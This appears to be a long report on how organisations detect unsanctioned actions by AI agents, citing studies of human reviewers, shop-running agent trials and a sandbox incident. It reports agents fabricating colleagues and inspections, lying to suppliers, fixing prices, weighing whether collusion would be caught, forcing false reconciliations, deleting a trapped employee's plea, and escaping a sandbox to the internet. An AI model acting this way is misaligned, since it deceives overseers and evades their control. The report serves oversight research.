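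Some people can still notice a strange order. The storekeeper has to find room for the coils, and the machine operators can see that they are not using them. Customers and vendors gave about a third of the tips in ACFE's study, and outsiders have also reported unsanctioned actions by AI systems. A tip is useful only if it reaches a person. If the agent reads the purchasing department's email, a supplier who emails about a strange order will get an answer from the agent that placed it. The plant could avoid this by printing a manager's telephone number on every purchase order.

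Employees also need a way to report suspicions. Of those who bypassed formal channels, 32 per cent went first to their direct supervisor, more than to anyone else, but a fully automated department may not have one. Small firms are particularly exposed, since only 24 per cent of the victims with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85 per cent of the larger ones. The plant doesn't need an expensive system, but the storekeeper should know who is responsible for the agent and be able to question an order without having to prove that anything is wrong.

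AI agents could also report wrongdoing themselves. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested how 16 models would treat a human informant's evidence. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to confront the chief executive and later sent a message asking for help because they were injured and trapped in the basement. The chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models did so in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help every time.

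The experiment shows that whether a warning gets deleted can depend on the model, which is a good reason not to let an agent delete messages from staff. It dates from January 2026, and newer models may behave differently. It also used one extreme story in which the wrongdoer was a human, so it doesn't show whether an agent would report another agent.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, but only under rules that include approved reporting channels, a check on whether the evidence supports the claim, and protection against false reports. A report would normally go first to the organisation's compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent or the internal route failed. Their detailed scheme covers reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent.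 They describe reporting on other agents as perhaps the hardest case to argue, because it is unclear how much one agent can learn about another's behaviour.

Having a second agent check the first one's wire orders at the plant would be closer to automated monitoring than to a tip from a colleague, because the second agent would look only where somebody had told it to. A storekeeper may mention the extra coils without being asked to look for them, just because they are blocking the door.

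## How well people catch errors when they review automated work

The calculations for the paperclip plant assumed that managers recognise 70 per cent of the bad actions they look at. In experiments, people who check automated work usually do worse. Psychologists identified several of the reasons long before people began supervising AI agents.

### Tired, bored and trusting reviewers

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines as a watch wore on. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps and press a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the next three, though the signals were no harder to see later. Psychologists still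 dispute whether continuous watching drains a limited mental resource or attention drifts because the task demands too little.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. After many pictures without a tool, they had learned to give up sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and that newly trained airport screeners are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare.

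This is a problem for the plant. If one action in 10,000 is unsanctioned, and the 200 a month that the purchasing manager must approve are no riskier than the rest, the manager will see an unsanctioned one about every four years.

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook its errors. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, explains this mainly by where people direct their attention. They give little attention to a machine that is usually right, especially when they have other work to do. A manager might overlook an oversized order because the system raised no alert, or approve one because the system recommended it. The review found both kinds of error in experts as well as novices, and found that training and instructions did not prevent them.

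### Experiments with AI systems' errors

The largest recent experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that, in its manual mode, asks for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

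An automated classifier blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 per cent. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was becoming the default, so a low human score helped its case. The company does not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects.

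In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's bill. The participants knew that the tests covered just basic functions, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

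In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but it often could not have exposed the fault. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal a missing refund, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. Beginners corrected 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

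Another proposal is to have people review something shorter than the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short AI-written rules stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct rules accurately but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have by guessing. They were equally confident in both cases.

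Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that looks things up and fills in forms on the web. In one trial, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether its answers were right. They recognised 39 to 65 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work. In an earlier trial, a participant believed the agent's log when it recorded three items in a shopping basket that held two.

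Reviewers with relevant expertise have not done much better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of these errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point errors.

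*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work, because its errors arose naturally in three real experiments. The person on each team caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of AI agents. These figures are low partly because other agents caught many errors. The agents found faults in code and logs, while the person was useful for seeing when a result made no physical sense.

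| Study | Reviewers | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine requests | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly of intermediate skill | Hidden faults in an agent's code | 39% (corrected) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Incorrect rules written by AI | 49% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | Wrong answers from a web agent | 39–65% |
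| *EduPanel* | Experts | Planted errors in an AI's ratings | 44% |
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | One person in each team | Agents' real errors | 12–26% |

None of these rates reaches the 70 per cent assumed for the plant. If one action in 1,000 were bad and the plant's manager recognised only 14 per cent of bad actions, the chance of recognising at least one bad action in 300 checks would be 4 per cent, down from 19 per cent at the assumed rate.

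A purchasing manager might catch more errors than the participants did, because a bad order would come out of the manager's own budget. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious task would get more checking. The manager also knows the plant, whereas most participants were seeing the material for the first time.

But the experiments also made errors far more common than they would be at work. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were faulty, as were half of the rules that Kaufman and colleagues used. Wolfe's results suggest that the same people would miss a larger share of faults if faults were rare. This may be why people caught the smallest share of planted errors in the experiment with only one bad item per session, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

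### What happened to review in real firms

Workplace records avoid the problem of artificial stakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 code changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

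As the workload grew, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a collapse of review, because if the company's checks had stopped keeping out bad code, some of it would have visibly broken things and developers would have had to remove it. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

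The flat rate does not show that human reviewers kept up, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. It also cannot count faults that nobody noticed, since somebody has to find a fault before undoing it:

share of changes reverted = share that are faulty × chance that someone notices and undoes them

Developers will revert 2 per cent of changes if 4 per cent are faulty and they notice and undo half of those, or if 8 per cent are faulty and they notice and undo only a quarter. A company where fewer people read the code could easily move from the first case to the second. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. A slow build-up of faults, or a security hole that nobody has used yet, would not appear in their figures.

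Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent on changes with no detected AI use.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agents' changes in popular projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes without a review in its sample fell from over half to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the 14 per cent for human-written changes. The two studies differ partly in method, as the second calculates a rate for each project before combining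 them so that a few huge projects don't dominate the result.

People may review automated work less carefully as they do more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30 per cent in the early half of each person's record to 37 per cent in the late half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

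Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it as closely. That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents were updated during the study. Stronger evidence for habit is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. If better code were the whole explanation, new reviewers late in the study should also have been more approving than new reviewers early in it.

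### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. This figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read the requests, because most are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve even more. The testers' failure to refuse dangerous commands is much better evidence of a problem.

Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests, and only 3 said they read the requests carefully.

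Approval fatigue, as people in the industry call it, matters for software that learns from a user's past approvals which actions to allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. A system that learned from approvals given out of exhaustion would mistake them for consent.

Experienced users who let an agent act without approving each step may still be supervising it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the general direction of the work and steps in occasionally may use their attention better than someone who approves 200 actions one by one, but they still have to notice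 problems in time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

### Oversight in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call some human review arrangements "fictional human oversight". A firm can truthfully record that a person approved every action even if that person had no practical way to judge or stop any of them. They say a reviewer may lack, for example, time, expertise, evidence or authority.

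Reviewers can lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. The reviewers at He's company were short of time after their workload doubled. Dissanayake's beginners lacked expertise but were no less confident for it. Evidence is often missing from the approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The OpenAI team that warned of a problem in May and got no adequate response lacked the authority to stop it, or at least could not get anyone else to stop it.

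Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

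The two articles cover expertise, evidence and authority. They do not mention time, unless "support" includes it, and they set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The provision on automation bias may achieve little if firms comply by issuing a warning, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias. Like the Act's logging rules, Article 14 will not apply before December 2027, and it would probably not cover the paperclip plant. Nannini and colleagues add that the European standard on oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

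### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planting test errors is the best-supported way to find out whether review works. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into the images that baggage screeners see. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend the same kind of measurement for AI oversight, along with tracking how long reviewers spend on each case. A high approval rate can result from either good agents or careless reviewers, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch shows which is the case.

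Planted errors may also improve detection. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. The searchers then missed fewer rare targets. In the nearest test with AI agents, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks. The share of hidden faults they corrected rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Some of that gain could come from practice, and it may not last. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

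At the plant, finance could add ten false orders a month to the 200 the manager reviews, block them from reaching the supplier and reveal them afterwards. About one order in 20 would then be bad, which should keep the manager alert. Adding only one a month would take less work, but it would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the manager caught 5 of 12 in a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent.

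Limits on workload have some experimental support too. Mackworth found that the decline disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment also suggests that shorter sessions would help. The benefit would be limited, though, since even fresh reviewers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions but do not test them. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they corrected the fault and 5.8 on the others, but correcting a fault itself takes time. A manager made to spend longer on each order might still not look at the right thing.

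The case for reserving review for consequential actions rests more on argument. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second system's reviewer will probably be clicking automatically by the time the dangerous action arrives, even though that system looks more cautious. Anthropic's records provide indirect support, as users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. However, people may just have more opinions about plans, so this does not prove that they would catch more of the dangerous ones.

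*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected how well users corrected them. This result favours limiting what an agent can do over relying on somebody to notice problematic actions.

Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential. When reviewers for *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The plant could avoid some of these disagreements with fixed rules, such as requiring approval for any new bank account. For the most serious actions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes adding a second human reviewer or asking a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"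 Asking the manager that question about the 14-tonne wire order might at least have drawn attention to the forecast.

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help reviewers, with disappointing results. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, comments describing the AI-written rules gave no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and more confident with poor comments than with none. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display for their web agent and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster but judged the answers no more accurately. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before.

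One reason is that a sensible account of the agent's method can distract reviewers from a wrong result. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the steps looked reasonable. Their recognition of wrong answers ranged from 39 per cent with a flowchart of those steps to 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the plant's approval screen would probably help reviewers more by showing the order book's 10.2 tonnes next to the agent's 14 than by explaining why the agent forecasts higher demand.

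## Trials in which AI agents ran shops and kept accounts

The experiments on reviewers tested one command or one answer at a time. In a few trials, an AI agent has run a whole business for weeks or months while people watched, which is closer to the paperclip plant. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools, took part in all the real-shop trials described here, the first with Anthropic.

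### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent about a month running a self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. The agent could not send real emails. Its orders went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and stocked the shop.

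The agent lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. It handed out discount codes, gave some goods away, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. A bookkeeper could have found most of this by comparing prices with costs and sales with receipts. The missed sale would not appear in the accounts because no transaction took place.

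The agent's own notes were also unreliable. On 31 March the agent cited a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After staff objected, it noted a meeting in which Anthropic's security team had told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. An auditor with only the notes would have found a tidy explanation, but could have learned from the security team that it was false.

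### Procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed several things at once. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent could collect payment before ordering, but it could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic counts the mandatory procedures among the changes that helped most, though the better models must have contributed too.

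The other addition was a second agent, named Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the supervisor approved about eight of the shop agent's requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Tracking only discounts would have made the supervisor look successful. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite the supervisor.

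Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic blames this for their similar blind spots. When an employee proposed setting the price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, neither agent objected, although a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

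### Who noticed, and how

| What the agent did | Who objected | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount | An employee | Almost all the customers were Anthropic staff |
| Charged $3 for a soft drink | A customer | The staff fridge next to it had the same drink free |
| Cited a talk with "Sarah" | An Andon Labs employee | Nobody of that name worked there |
| Agreed to the onion contract | An employee | The law of 1958 |
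| Offered an employee work as a guard at $10 an hour | Another employee | The agent had no authority to hire, and the minimum wage was higher |
| Announced that a customer was now chief executive | The project's overseers | They had already given the job to the second agent |

These people read what the agent had written and knew something that contradicted it, so they didn't need the accounts. At the plant, the storekeeper and the sales team have that kind of knowledge, but they may never see the agent's messages to suppliers.

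Problems sometimes continued after they were noticed. After the objection to the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's employees were also unusually attentive. They understood AI systems and tried from the start to make this one misbehave for fun, which a purchasing department would have less time to do. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the same in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents there started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

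### Invented colleagues and an invented inspection

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with just over $14,000 in total sales. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff read almost every conversation with customers. Other AI systems scanned the agents' messages, reasoning and tool use in real time, a short stretch at a time, and another model later searched longer histories for misconduct. The real-time monitors often could not tell whether an agent's statement was true because they lacked context.

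The agents invented evidence of checks. When one of the company's founders asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent described a team of four, at least two of whom reviewed every price change. When asked for their names, it made up four. The same model, asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, supplied a date, a list of findings and a link to a report that did not exist. Another agent described a purchasing tool it did not have, and kept claiming to have it when an employee challenged it.

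The agent's answer about prices describes a sound segregation of duties, and an external auditor who asked how the firm approved prices might have accepted it. The founder knew it was false because the team would have been his own colleagues. An outsider could ask to meet one of the four people or look for them on the payroll, and could ask the inspector for the inspection report. Andon Labs found that nearly all such inventions were attempts to please whoever was asking, and adds that deception is hard to tell from forgetfulness.

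Preventive checks worked well where they applied. A person reviewing outgoing email stopped a message in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its vending business. Someone posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person had to make the final purchase.

The check on purchases did not cover what an agent promised customers. During a "happy hour", an agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone asked whether the sale was affordable, and it then cancelled orders. It estimated that the goods would have cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. The paperclip plant would have the same gap if finance approved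 every payment but let the agent issue credit notes and discounts unchecked.

### Profit that a bank balance cannot judge

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending business for a year. Suppliers may cheat and deliveries may arrive late. The agent is scored on the money it has at the end, and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise that amount. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the headline score averages five runs for each model.

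An agent's final balance is a poor guide to its conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 with earlier models that had variously formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct. But it finished with much less money than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and often left its machine nearly empty.

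Misconduct does not reliably raise an agent's earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and proposed price-fixing to competitors, yet earned less than Opus 4.7. A low balance is therefore not evidence that an agent acted honestly.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending simulation, with an average closing balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that it fabricated supplier bids. TechFeed reports that in a version of the simulation where agents compete, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 did not tell Kimi K3 for a week that it had broken an agreement between them. It also ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported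 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in the company's own tests, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

| Conduct | Immediate effect on the balance | Where a real firm could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a fraudulent supplier | Lowers it | Payments with no goods received |
| Leaving the machine nearly empty | Lowers it | Stock count |
| Promising a refund and not paying it | Raises it | Customers' complaints, compared with payments |
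| Inventing a rival quote | Raises it | Messages to suppliers, compared with quotes on file |
| Fixing prices with competitors | Raises it | Messages to competitors |

Reconciliation also fails to detect a refund that was promised but never paid. Suppose the plant's agent promises a stationer a £500 refund for bent clips, then neither records nor pays it. The ledger and the bank statement match because the £500 is in neither. Finance could find the missing refund by sending the stationer a statement of account and asking whether anything was missing, as long as the reply did not go to the agent.

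Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs staff tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides what to refuse by how easily others could detect the conduct, rather than by how much harm it does. If so, finding no outright fraud would give a firm little assurance that the model wasn't misbehaving in ways that are harder to detect. The evidence for this is thin. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 further simulations and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, but a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to it. One run gives a more direct sign that detection matters to these models. Opus 4.8 considered in its written reasoning whether anyone would report it for collusion, then joined in and raised its main drinks prices by about a third.

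Simulated customers lose nothing, and the models often recognize this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The same model might treat real customers better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from real business. The simulation also has no auditors, and its operator can read all the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, while few firms would monitor a profitable agent that closely.

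### Books that agree for the wrong reason

In 2025 Penrose, an AI company in New York, tested AI models' bookkeeping on real data. In the test, called AccountingBench, models closed a software company's books month by month for a year. The best were within 1 per cent of the correct figures after the first month, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Errors then accumulated, since each month starts from the balances of the one before. Penrose also found that when an account did not reconcile, some models brought in unrelated transactions to make the totals agree.

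A false entry that makes the ledger match the bank statement is worse than an open error because it hides the mistake. Suppose the plant's ledger shows £48,200 in the bank but the bank's statement shows £47,000, because the agent paid a supplier £1,200 and forgot to record it. If the agent now records £1,200 of "bank charges", the two figures agree and the reconciliation passes. But the ledger still lists the supplier's invoice as unpaid, so the plant may pay it twice.

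Reconciliation works as a check only if the system being checked cannot create the entries that make the accounts match. Some of the dishonest employees in ACFE's study also forced reconciliations, so the problem is not new. The plant could have software save the initial difference before anyone makes adjustments, and require a document for each correction. In the example, there would be no bank notice to support the charges. Someone in finance would learn more from reading the list of corrections than from seeing only that the final figures matched.

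In a later, broader test, the accounting-software company DualEntry set 101 separate tasks, including 12 on bank reconciliation and 12 on closing the month. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 general-purpose models scored 77.3 per cent. With only 12 questions in a category, one answer changes that category's score by about eight points. Separate tasks also cannot show whether an error in January distorts December's accounts, or what a model does when a year's books don't balance.

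Current models probably make fewer mistakes than those Penrose tested, which would leave fewer differences to explain. But if a model still forced the last few to match, finance staff would have less reason to look for them.

### Gloves, napkins and a forgotten policy

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The agent had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's working memory.

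The baristas noticed the gloves, which a three-way match would have passed, just as it passed the plant's 14 tonnes of wire. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), they put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". They also had to explain to the agent that the café had no stove for the 120 eggs. When the agent realised it had made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that suppliers never agreed to take part, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That check would also have caught some of the orders before the café paid for them.

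Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the café took in, or more. The café's sales records and the AI provider's bill are enough to show this.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent gave warnings and arranged training for months, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. A payroll clerk checking clock-in times could have reported the lateness in the second week.

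Accounts also differ on how much the agent decides. In *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's agent responds to a request for logs that separate human decisions from the AI's, and says that it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk in the shop said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. A log of the agent's instructions would therefore not show what happened in the shop, and only a full audit trail could settle the disagreement.

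These businesses are small, and none of them tests a material balance or a control chart. Their staff also have unusual protection. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone. A worker at the paperclip plant whose shifts and bonus depended on the agent might hesitate to put its mistakes on display.

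## How real unsanctioned actions by AI systems were discovered

Everyone around Andon Labs' shops knew that an AI was in charge and half expected it to make mistakes. In the incidents below, the first sign was usually a more routine problem, such as a firewall alert or a crashed server. Staff often attributed it to an outside hacker, a software fault or a test that was bound to look alarming.

### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

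In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software, to measure how well its models could hack. It switched off some of its usual safeguards so that they would not hide the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. Most of the trouble began with an internal service that the agents could reach, which supplied software packages.

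The main source for what people noticed is OpenAI's own technical report, which is detailed and often unflattering to the company. OpenAI says outside advisers helped validate its key findings. METR sent investigators to OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and everything before 26 June. METR therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of why the early warnings failed.

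On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. OpenAI says that around that date an internal team observed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

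People at OpenAI had seen the two main elements of the July incident more than six weeks before it, but Lemieux and Abouzeid relate that their warning got no adequate response. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A simpler reason may also be that models in training often find ways to cheat on their tasks, and OpenAI is constantly patching the tricks it discovers. A team that sees a lot of cheating may not treat one more case as an emergency.

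On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

This time the scanning was detected and correctly traced to an evaluation, but it was then wrongly judged to be acceptable. That mistake is easy to make because a test of hacking skill is bound to set off hacking alarms. Knowing that an evaluation caused the scanning does not establish that the scanning was allowed. OpenAI had set the agents to attack the software in their tasks, not the network around it. The purchasing manager at the paperclip plant would make the same mistake by tracing an odd payment to the agent and closing the matter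 because the agent makes payments.

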